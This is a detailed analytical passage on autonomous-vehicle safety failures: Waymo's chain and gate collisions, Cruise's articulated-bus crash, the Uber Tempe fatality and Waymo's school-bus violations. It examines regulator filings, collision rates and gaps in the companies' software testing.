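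Ten days later the list had grown to 31 incidents. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) cites posts on Reddit, X, Instagram and YouTube. The pole crash is on the list because of a video. NHTSA wrote that several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", and that some incidents happened near pedestrians. It asked Waymo for video of the 30 seconds before each impact, matching renderings of the planned path and the predicted movement of other road users, and an explanation of each decision. This material should show whether detection or response failed in each case.

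The agency sent a second letter on 11 June, the day after Waymo filed the pole recall. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) the definition of a traffic control device includes gates and chains that control traffic on private property. By that definition a chain across an entrance is an instruction not to enter, and a car that found a gap beside it would still be in the wrong. NHTSA also asked:

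- what tests and simulations Waymo had run on these behaviours, with the measures and criteria it used;
- how Waymo detects gated property and makes sure that its cars are authorised to be there;
- how it deals with barriers that someone moves after Waymo has mapped the area;
- how many miles the cars had driven each month, with and without a human supervisor, and how many incidents they had.

An outsider would need answers to roughly these questions to judge slice coverage. Waymo does not answer them in its recall reports.

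NHTSA closed the evaluation on 25 July 2025, after 14 months, without further action. Shepardson (2025) reports in *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* that the agency cited the two recalls and its analysis of the data. By then NHTSA had counted 367 reports, including 109 crashes and one injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, from the consumer site CarComplaints. If all 16 barrier collisions are among the 109 crashes, they make up about one in seven. In closing the evaluation, NHTSA did not find that the cars now handle barriers well.

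### A rough rate

*Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), gives Waymo's driverless mileage as 9.1 million miles in 2023 and 40 million in 2024. The first of the 16 collisions happened in December 2022, but that month adds very little mileage because Waymo passed its first million driverless miles only in January 2023 (Waymo, 2023). The total is about 49 million miles, or slightly less without the last weeks of 2024. That makes 0.33 barrier collisions per million miles, or one every 3 million miles. With only 16 events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.5 per million miles.

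This figure doesn't account for how often the cars encountered a barrier. If a Waymo found a closed or closing barrier in its path once every 1,000 miles, the fleet had 49,000 such encounters and hit one barrier in 3,000, which would be a respectable result. If it found one every 50,000 miles, there were fewer than 1,000 encounters and it hit one in 61, which would be poor. No public figure shows which is closer. Most driverless miles are on ordinary streets, where there are no chains or gates, so the collision rate per mile can fall just because the fleet expands on those streets.

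No comparable rate exists for human drivers either, because someone who scrapes a gate in a car park seldom tells the police. To make a fair comparison, Teoh and colleagues removed 88 of 977 robotaxi incidents because they did not happen on public roads, and 76 because they were not crashes, such as a parking gate arm striking the car. Waymo's headline comparisons count crashes with injuries or air bag deployments. Its record of fewer injury crashes than human drivers therefore gives almost no information about how its cars handle chains and gates.

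### Chains after the update

Waymo finished installing the new software across its fleet on 26 December 2024 and claimed that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions. It did not give collision rates from before or after the update, and its cars have continued to hit chains.

In April 2025, a Waymo vehicle hit a metal chain at a car park entrance in Tempe (NHTSA, *Report 30270-10631*, 2025). Another hit a chain in Phoenix the same month, but Waymo learned of the damage only on 26 June (NHTSA, *Report 30270-11297*, 2025). This delay suggests that other light contacts may never enter the data. A third collision followed in Tempe in May (NHTSA, *Report 30270-10891*, 2025), then two in Los Angeles in June (NHTSA, *Report 30270-11193*, 2025; NHTSA, *Report 30270-11239*, 2025) and one in Austin in September, at 8 mph (NHTSA, *Report 30270-11805*, 2025).

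Three of the six happened between midnight and 3:30 a.m. and the others in the morning, so darkness was not necessary for them to occur. Darkness may have contributed, but car parks are also more likely to be chained off at night.

Six collisions in six months could still mean the cars had improved. Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, about 221 million of them since the start of 2025. That averages 12 million a month, up from 2 million a month in 2023 and 2024. Even if the cars drove only half that average between April and September 2025, six collisions would be one every 6 million miles, half the earlier rate. But six is a minimum, and it counts only collisions with chains. The reporting rules also changed in June 2025, so a touch that causes no damage may no longer be reported.

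### Comparative risk and the competent driver

Waymo wrote in its filing that its internal safety processes had already identified chains and gates as "an area for improvement", and that software updates were under way when NHTSA opened its evaluation. This is evidence that Waymo's monitoring worked without a regulator's prompting, but also that the company knew of the weakness while its cars were still driving into barriers. Waymo does not say when it identified the problem. The first of the 16 collisions happened 17 months before the evaluation opened, and the fleet did not have the full remedy until two years after that collision.

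Waymo also discussed with NHTSA how to evaluate the "comparative risk" of automated vehicles, but the filing does not describe either side's position. An argument from comparative risk would probably involve comparing the 16 low-speed scrapes, none of which injured anyone, in 49 million miles with the harm human drivers would have done over the same distance. A company that delayed its whole service until its vehicles could reliably avoid chains might prevent some dented bumpers but lead to more serious crashes by the people who drove instead.

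NHTSA's phrase about a competent driver sets a different test, which is whether the car avoids an object that almost anyone would avoid, however well it drives elsewhere. Teoh and colleagues make the related point that average human crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so a system with a lower rate is not necessarily safe. Low-speed collisions can also be dangerous. The chain in San Francisco brought down a road sign, which could have fallen on someone.

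Waymo could have kept its service running while keeping its cars out of car parks with gates or chains until the new software was ready, and picked up passengers on the street. In the crash reports that include a field for the operational design domain, Waymo marked the car as within that domain at the time, so it had not excluded these places.

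## An articulated bus, a towed truck and a pedestrian with a bicycle: errors in prediction

A robotaxi has to forecast how a bus, a towed pickup or a person on foot will move, and each can move in many ways. Such forecasts failed in a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix and an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona. The Uber crash killed a woman, and it is the only one of these cases in which investigators published the software's second-by-second record of what it computed.

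### Forecasting from the hidden half of a bus

An articulated bus has two sections connected by a flexible joint. On 23 March 2023, an articulated San Francisco city bus pulled out from a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car, whose software registered both sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section completely blocked the car's view of the front one. The bus slowed to a stop, and the car braked too late and hit it at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*. Nobody was hurt. Cruise called the damage to its car minor, while Claims Journal (2023) called it moderate.

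Cruise judged that the bus had behaved reasonably and predictably, and traced the error to how its software predicted the movement of articulated vehicles. The software treated the bus as two linked sections, with the rear following the predicted path of the front. This model is sensible for turns, where the rear of a long vehicle cuts the corner. Once the front section was out of sight, the software could only estimate its movement, and predicted that it would keep moving with the traffic and that the rear would follow.

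The car still had a clear view of the rear section, which was slowing down. The two sections are joined, so the front had to be slowing too. Cruise's account suggests that the software used this connection only to infer the rear section's motion from the front's.

A robotaxi has good reason to remember objects it can no longer see. If it forgot a pedestrian as soon as she walked behind a van, it might drive into her when she came out. The Waymo that killed a cat in San Francisco would have needed such a memory to stay stopped. But a remembered speed soon goes out of date. Suppose a bus travelling at 6 metres per second starts to brake at 2 m/s² as its front disappears from view. A forecast that assumes constant speed will place the bus 1 metre too far ahead after one second, 4 metres after two and 9 metres after three.

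The recall report lists three conditions that had to occur together: the software first perceived both sections of the bus, the rear section then completely hid the front, and the bus slowed down close to the car within a few seconds of that. The first condition is surprising because perceiving more of the bus seems to have made the forecast worse. If the car had never detected the front section, the software might have treated the rear as an ordinary vehicle and followed its measured speed.

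### The cost of a second

Cruise has not published the car's speed before it braked or its distance from the bus, so these numbers are invented. A car is travelling at 9 metres per second (20 mph) when the bus ahead stops with its rear bumper 15 metres away. The car brakes at 5 m/s², which is firm but not an emergency stop, and needs 8.1 metres to stop.

| Delay before braking | Distance covered during the delay | Distance left | Result |
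|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 15 m | Stops 6.9 m short |
| 0.5 s | 4.5 m | 10.5 m | Stops 2.4 m short |
| 1 s | 9 m | 6 m | Hits the bus at 10 mph |
| 1.5 s | 13.5 m | 1.5 m | Hits the bus at 18 mph |

A half-second delay reduces the car's margin and would probably go unnoticed from outside, but another half-second causes a crash. The same wrong forecast could therefore have occurred many times without a collision. Cruise looked into how often the problem had arisen before, but reported only that there had been no other collisions, not how often its cars had braked late and still stopped in time.

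### Seventy days

Cruise introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January 2023. The crash happened 70 days later, and Cruise installed corrected software two days after that. The recall covered 300 copies of the driving system and two families of software versions, numbered by the dates 12 January and 9 February. Cruise had therefore released at least one more version without noticing the fault.

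The dates suggest a regression. The earlier software lacked the part that caused the error, although Cruise does not state that it would have braked in time for this bus. Cruise wrote that its cars "encounter buses like this one every day" and had never caused such a collision. Running both versions on the same recorded bus encounters would have revealed the fault only if the recordings included a bus whose rear section hid its front section and which then braked.

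Cruise regarded the fault as exceptionally rare. Its cars had driven over a million miles without a driver, and it found in extensive simulations that similar collisions were extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions. The mileage is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the miles driven after 12 January could have tested the January software, and Cruise does not give that figure. The simulations are more relevant because they varied the circumstances of the crash itself, but Cruise has not published them.

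Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the full version of its filing, gives "an abundance of caution" as one reason for reporting a single minor collision. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a later fault in how its cars treated school buses, which was another regression.

### A pickup on its front wheels

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along a centre turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to the right. A Waymo robotaxi came up from behind in that lane, and its front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop. A few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup, which was still taking up parts of two lanes.

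According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), both cars were moving in the same direction as the pickup and slightly faster. Neither was carrying passengers, and the collisions caused minor damage and no injuries.

The pickup was at a strange angle because its front wheels were turned. A vehicle towed backwards with its rear end raised rolls on its front wheels, which can steer. If they are straight, the vehicle lines up behind the tow truck, as a trailer does. If they are turned, it moves sideways until they point in the direction of travel, and then stays at that angle. Waymo described the turned wheels as a significant steering angle on the rearmost axle of the towed vehicle.

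If the pickup extends 5 metres behind the point where it is attached and its front wheels are turned by 20 degrees, its far end will settle about 1.7 metres to one side, roughly half the width of a lane. By contrast, if an ordinary trailer with its wheels 4 metres behind the hitch leaves a bend at an angle of 20 degrees and the truck then drives straight, the trailer will be within 3 degrees of straight after 8 metres.

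The software may have expected the pickup to move like an ordinary trailer and swing back behind the tow truck, out of the Waymo's lane. Or it may have given too much weight to the direction the pickup faced, which was almost opposite to its direction of travel. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong prediction to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles, which fits either explanation. Waymo has not published the path its software predicted.

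In both explanations, a general rule about vehicles outweighed the evidence from this particular vehicle. By the time the second Waymo arrived, the pickup had been travelling at an angle for several minutes. A car following it for even a few seconds could have detected that the angle was not changing.

### Two collisions, one fault

Cruise's collision depended on the timing of a bus's braking, so a slightly different approach might have avoided it. The Phoenix fault seems less sensitive to such details, because two cars approached the pickup separately and both hit it. Waymo considered the chance of encountering such a combination "exceptionally low" and may well be right, but a rare situation can still cause a collision nearly every time a car meets it. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether other robotaxis passed the pickup safely that day.

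Waymo told the police about the collisions the same day and NHTSA four days later. It began installing new software on 20 December 2023 and finished on 12 January 2024. After four more conversations with NHTSA, Waymo's Safety Board decided on 7 February to issue a recall. Waymo submitted its report on 13 February, a month after the last of the 444 affected vehicles had received the update (NHTSA, 2024). Waymo called the recall voluntary in its public statement, while it wrote in its filing that the purpose was to fulfil "relevant notification obligations".

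The recalled software dates back to 17 March 2022, 21 months before the collisions. The record contains no evidence that an earlier version handled such a pickup better, so comparing versions would probably not have revealed the problem. To find it, the developer would have had to think of the situation, or search its recorded drives for vehicles that move in one direction while pointing in another. Philip Koopman asked how testing could have missed an object as obvious as the Phoenix pole. That criticism is much weaker for a pickup with turned wheels behind a badly driven tow truck.

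### Tempe: 5.6 seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV belonging to Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, was travelling north on Mill Avenue in Tempe. The test vehicle had Uber's developmental driving system and an operator in the driver's seat. It was going 39 mph when it hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing.

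The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains a table of how the software labelled her and where it forecast she would go. Uber supplied the data and a playback of the sensor readings. The main entries are:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
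| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane and path |

The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the lidar made the later detections. The software never labelled her as a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would be in the SUV's path until the last 1.5 seconds.

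### The lost history and the missing goal

Uber's software forecast an object's path from the positions where the sensors had already detected it and from a goal assigned according to its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of travelling along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

Each time the software changed the woman's label, it stopped using her position history. A single position gives no information about speed, so the forecast relied on the new label. The software predicted that a "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along its lane and that an "other" would stay where it was. It did not predict that an object with any of these labels would cross the road.

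Extending the line through the pedestrian's detected positions would have put her in front of the SUV, however the software classified her. At a typical walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she moved about 4 metres between the first detection and the "bicycle" label 2.6 seconds before impact, and had a little under 4 metres left to walk.

The correct label would not have been enough by itself. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical account behind the final report, explains that the software assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crossing. To predict that such a person would cross, it relied on their measured speed and had to keep detecting them as a pedestrian. A person pushing a bicycle at night, partly hidden by its frame and wheels, is harder to label than a person walking alone. The NTSB does not explain why the labels kept changing, and it notes that identifying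 objects is difficult for any automated driving system.

### A second without braking

The forecast 2.5 seconds before impact came at about the last moment when the SUV could still have stopped within Uber's braking limits. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly it could build up. Under those limits, stopping from 45 mph takes roughly 42 metres, so the SUV would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact, but the software detected the emergency at 1.2 seconds.

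The software then withheld braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do whenever avoiding a collision would need more than the permitted braking. Uber wanted to prevent violent stops for false alarms, the same concern Ford gave for ignoring stationary objects at motorway speed. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert her when the second began. When it ended, the SUV could not avoid a crash within the braking limits, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The SUV had lost a few miles per hour by then, but only because its route turned right at the next junction.

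Uber later removed the delay and let the brakes build up force four times as quickly. With those changes, if the SUV had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would have hit the woman at roughly 23 mph instead of 39. This simple calculation assumes the brakes responded at once.

The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

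### Fifty thousand trips

Uber's vehicles had already driven the route about 50,000 times, or around 560,000 miles at 11.2 miles a lap. This mileage is weak evidence of how the software handled people crossing between junctions, because trips past an empty pavement did not test this.

Uber's crash record contained no warning either. From September 2016 until the Tempe crash, its test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber vehicle. The Uber vehicle hit something in only two. It hit a bent bollard in one and, after the operator took over, a parked car in the other.

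Uber knew that people crossed the road away from crossings. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for such pedestrians, but its software had no goal to assign them when forecasting their movements. Operators told investigators that they encountered these pedestrians while the system was driving, "routinely" according to one passage of the NTSB's report and "occasionally" according to another. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk and managed it with additional safeguards.

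Volvo had equipped the SUV with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber's system switched it off while driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its own system on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

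Uber also replayed the crash by running its September 2018 software on the recorded sensor data. This version kept an object's history when the label changed and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing at any location. Uber reported that the software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at 88 metres, and would have braked in time. The result is plausible, but Uber produced it itself, and the new version contained other changes. Engineers who know which crash they have to prevent are likely to do well on that crash. The replay does not show how the software would have handled a person pushing a pram or a wheelchair.

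### Known types in unusual configurations

Articulated buses, pickups and pedestrians are all familiar to developers, and a test programme organised by object type could have covered all three. The predictions failed because of how the objects were arranged. One section of the bus hid the other, the pickup's wheels held it at an angle, and the woman was pushing a bicycle across a part of the road where the software did not account for anyone crossing.

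A slice like this is easy to overlook within a larger one, as with the Phoenix poles. If an articulated bus pulls out ahead of the car in one in 20 encounters, its rear completely hides its front in one in 20 of those, and it brakes within a few seconds in one in 10 of those, then only one encounter in 4,000 meets all three conditions.

Multiplying the three separately estimated frequencies assumes that the conditions are independent. On a real street they tend to occur together, so the product would underestimate how often the dangerous combination occurs. For example, a bus leaving its stop in heavy traffic has to turn across the lane, which puts its rear section between its front section and the cars behind, and it may have to brake almost at once for the queue ahead.

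The same reasoning applies to Tempe, where the conditions were much more ordinary. People often push bicycles across a road away from crossings, and many do it after dark. Tempe is the strongest evidence of a testing gap among the three failures, because Uber's staff had been encountering people who crossed between junctions and the software was not designed to account for them. The Cruise case is weaker evidence because the collision needed precise timing, but the software had changed only ten weeks earlier and could have been compared with an older version. The towed pickup is the weakest, because it combined an improper tow, a turned axle and a truck in the wrong lane, and no earlier version of the software is known to have handled that combination.

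Such combinations are easier to find in prediction than in the other steps, because a developer can check every forecast against what the object did next, without waiting for a collision or having anyone label the data. If the software forecast that a bus would move 10 metres in two seconds and it moved only 6, the recording contains a 4-metre error even if the car stopped comfortably. Sorting the errors by size would bring unusual configurations to the top of the list, including ones no engineer had thought to name.

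## School buses: a rule dropped after an update

In September 2025 some Waymo robotaxis began stopping for school buses and then driving past them while children could still be crossing. Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release that changed how its cars predict the intentions of other road users. It finished installing a fix on 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. Its cars kept passing stopped school buses that winter, and in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked.

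### What a stopped school bus requires

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. In Texas, drivers must stop completely when the bus's lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, and wait until the bus moves again, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The stop arm is a hinged stop sign that swings out from the left side of the bus. On an undivided road, oncoming drivers must stop too. Georgia has a similar rule and increased the penalties in 2024 with Addy's Law, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

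A moving school bus is a long, slow vehicle that a robotaxi can follow or overtake. When the bus stops and its driver switches on the red lights, it signals other traffic to stop. The software has to tell these two states apart from a few small parts of the bus. The stop sign on the arm is about 45 centimetres across, so at a focal length of 1,000 pixels it spans 9 pixels from 50 metres away. The lamps flash, so they are dark in some frames and the software has to compare several. The bus also hides the arm from cars on its right.

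The car also has to keep waiting until the bus turns off its signals. A robotaxi that waited behind every stopped delivery van would block the street, so its software needs rules for driving around stopped vehicles. The software must suspend those rules for a school bus.

Waymo said in its recall report that its cars could still detect pedestrians while driving past a bus. That lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. A child who runs out from in front of the bus at 3 metres per second, starting 1.5 metres from the car's path, reaches that path in half a second. A car travelling at 20 mph with the same half-second reaction time covers about 4.5 metres before it brakes, and another 4 metres in an emergency stop.

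### A courtesy that overrode the rule

Before the release of 20 August 2025, Waymo's software was already designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. That release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, introduced a new prediction method that sometimes caused the software to treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way.

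The two rules conflict only when the software predicts that the bus is about to pull out, because a waiting car is not in the way of a bus that is staying put. The courtesy rule then requires the car to move, and the school bus rule requires it to stay. Waymo's remedy ensures that the car does not prioritize clearing the way over staying stopped. This wording suggests that the older software already had the priorities wrong, but that this did no harm until the new predictions brought the two rules into conflict. If so, engineers could have found the weakness before August by giving the older software an artificial prediction that the bus was about to leave.

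In the first known event, on 22 September, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus but drove on before the bus had retracted its arm. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and the car received no citation. In October its engineers investigated why its cars were passing stopped school buses more often, and identified the fault. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known event.

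Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, but to no collisions. Its Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and decided on 2 December to issue a recall, which the company filed on 10 December.

As with Cruise's articulated bus, the previous release did not have the fault, so Waymo could have considered going back to it in October. That would also have undone whatever the August release had improved, and Waymo does not discuss the option in its report. Waymo does say that the rate had increased, which implies that its cars had sometimes passed stopped school buses before and that the company was measuring how often.

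### What the bus cameras recorded

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October 2025 because of a news report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the event, which happened on 22 September. A driverless Waymo came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped at first, then steered round the front of the bus and drove away along its left side, passing children getting off, the crossing arm that keeps children from walking too close to the front of the bus, and the stop arm. NHTSA thought it highly likely that there had been other such incidents because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

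Waymo said the bus partly blocked the driveway and the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, a TechCrunch article from December 2025. That would be a perception failure, whereas the recall describes a car that recognises the signals and leaves anyway. This may not be the incident in Waymo's chronology, despite the shared date, because the car in the chronology only slowed to 5 mph.

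The news from Atlanta prompted the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas to search the video from its buses. None of its drivers had reported a Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district has had cameras on all its buses since 2016. A district without cameras could have had as many violations without knowing about them.

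The search had turned up 19 violations by 20 November, an average of 1.5 a week, according to Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The letter dates five of the violations to after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district about its software updates. The fix was still reaching cars between 5 and 17 November, so some of those five violations may have involved cars running the old software. TechCrunch dated all five to after 17 November, which would mean that the finished fix failed at once.

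The recall does not explain all the violations. In Austin, they began in the first week of school in August, about a month before most cars had the new release. Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The May violation came three months before the release existed. Videos from Atlanta show a Waymo crossing a double yellow line at least three times, which looks more like overtaking a stalled vehicle than making way for a bus.

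Austin ISD demanded that Waymo stop its service from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. On 24 November, Topka, NHTSA's head of defects investigation, asked Waymo whether it had suspended service during those hours or planned to, whether it had fixed the software, and whether it would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo agreed to the recall but kept driving at those hours (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). A suspension would have prevented almost all further violations in Austin, but it would also have moved some passengers into cars with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally.

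### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he believed the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). That is a low standard, since human drivers in the United States illegally pass school buses about 39.3 million times a year, according to a 2025 survey cited by the trade magazine School Bus Fleet.

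By January 2026 Austin's cameras had recorded 24 violations by Waymo cars and more than 7,000 by all vehicles, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Waymo cars therefore committed about one violation in 300. They broke the rule less often than the average driver if they made up more than one in 300 of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus, but neither Waymo nor the district has published that share.

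The district also found that 98% of the drivers it cites do not offend again, whereas Waymo offended repeatedly. This comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because a whole fleet meets far more school buses than a single driver does. But a company can correct every car at once after a citation, so repeated violations after a fix are more telling than those before it.

### After the fix

In early December the district offered Waymo its buses and a car park for further tests. Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Waymo described the session as a joint collection of data on "various light patterns and conditions". The recall concerned a wrong priority, not a failure to see lights, so Waymo's interest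 in light patterns suggests it was also working on how its cars recognise the signals.

Further violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 and 14 January. Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transport, said the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, which a driver may pass after stopping. These five violations came within eight weeks of the district's letter. If schools were closed for about three of those weeks, the rate was one per week of classes, compared with 1.5 before. With so few events, the underlying rate could be between about 0.3 and 2.3, so Austin's figures do not show whether the fix helped.

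The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an event on 12 January. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, a school bus was stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights on and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

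The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who advise the company's cars from a distance. While it waited, a fourth car passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers.

The August release does not explain this event. The car had stopped correctly, and the immediate error was a person's. It was still a failure of the whole system, because Waymo's design let the car proceed on one wrong answer. Forty days earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo what criteria the software or remote assistance uses to decide that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus.

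A single answer from an agent should not settle whether a bus's signals are on, as an invented example shows. If the software is 90% sure that the signals are on, and agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time, the chance that they are on is still about 16% after an agent answers "No". If the software was 99% sure at first, that chance is 67%, and the car should trust its own sensors. An unnecessary wait takes only about a minute, which is a reason to stay put even at 16%. The NTSB has not published how confident the Waymo's software was, or what the agent could see.

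Waymo responded to the NTSB investigation by saying that none of the events had involved a collision and that it was safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The NTSB later added another event in Austin, on 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*). Philip Koopman expects the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, which would be 2027 at the earliest (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

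### The recall query

NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation on 6 November 2026 and opened a recall query, RQ26006, on 2,895 vehicles. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, notes that NHTSA withheld the total as confidential and listed only eight citations from Austin.

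The public counts, however, show more violations before the remedy date than after it. Austin had 14 before 5 November 2025 and Atlanta had six by 11 November, so at least 20 came before the remedy date. The public record contains at most about 15 after that date, counting all five disputed cases from Austin and three that Atlanta added by the end of January. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) puts Atlanta's total at nine by then. Either NHTSA knows of later incidents that the districts never published, or it left out many of the earlier ones.

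The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it, because the faulty release was on most cars for about two months and the period after the fix lasted almost a year. Judging the fix requires the rate of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus. NHTSA may be able to calculate that rate, because in December 2025 it asked Waymo how many such encounters each car had, but Waymo's answers do not appear to be public.

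Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If that count is complete, it is strong evidence of a change, and would suggest that a later change worked where the recall remedy had not. Austin's schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between the end of March and early November, and at the earlier rates of 1 to 1.5 violations a week the cameras would have caught 20 to 30. But a citation requires a camera and someone to review the video, and the first event in Waymo's own chronology did not lead to one. Waymo could show whether its vehicles have improved by publishing the rate that its engineers were already tracking in October 2025.

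### A test set for every release

Unlike most rare object types, school buses give a developer plenty of examples. Peña said in January 2026 that Waymo's cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. The cars must have waited properly in most of them, and engineers can test new software on the recordings of those encounters by flagging any moment when it plans to move off while the bus's signals are on. Replays are often unreliable because the recorded traffic cannot react to the new software, but that matters less here because the bus stands still whatever the car does.

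A test set would need roughly 4,200 recorded encounters with stopped school buses to have a 95% chance of showing at least one failure, if the failure rate matched the citation rate. This estimate assumes that the fleet met 2,000 stopped buses a week in the autumn of 2025. It would then have met about 17,000 between mid-September and mid-November, and the 12 citations amount to about one per 1,400 encounters. The fleet would collect 4,200 encounters in about two weeks. The true failure rate was probably higher, because many districts have no cameras to record violations, so a smaller set might have been enough.

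The test set's pass mark matters as much as its size. None of the events in the recall involved a collision, so a test that counted only collisions would have passed them all. The test would have to check whether the car stopped and whether it stayed stopped until it could legally go. NHTSA's definition of the behaviour under investigation is a good guide because it covers the time from when the stop arm begins to extend until the bus has finished loading.

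The incidents show what else the set would have had to vary:

| What to vary | Cases to include | Evidence of the need |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the stop | Arm extending, children crossing, arm retracting | Car left before the arm retracted, 22 September |
| Direction of approach | From behind, oncoming, from a side street with the arm hidden | Atlanta, 22 September |
| Bus | Different manufacturers, lamp patterns and daylight | Tests with seven buses in Austin |
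| Predicted movement | Bus about to pull out, another priority vehicle nearby | The recalled software |
| Other drivers | Cars passing the bus while the robotaxi waits | Austin, 12 January |
| Remote answer | Correct, wrong and late | Austin, 12 January |

It would also need cases in which the car should drive on, such as a school bus parked without its lights on or a city bus at a stop. Without them, software that refused to pass any bus would score perfectly. Tests for closed lanes, which Waymo's cars have also entered repeatedly, would likewise need both temporary signals and look-alikes.

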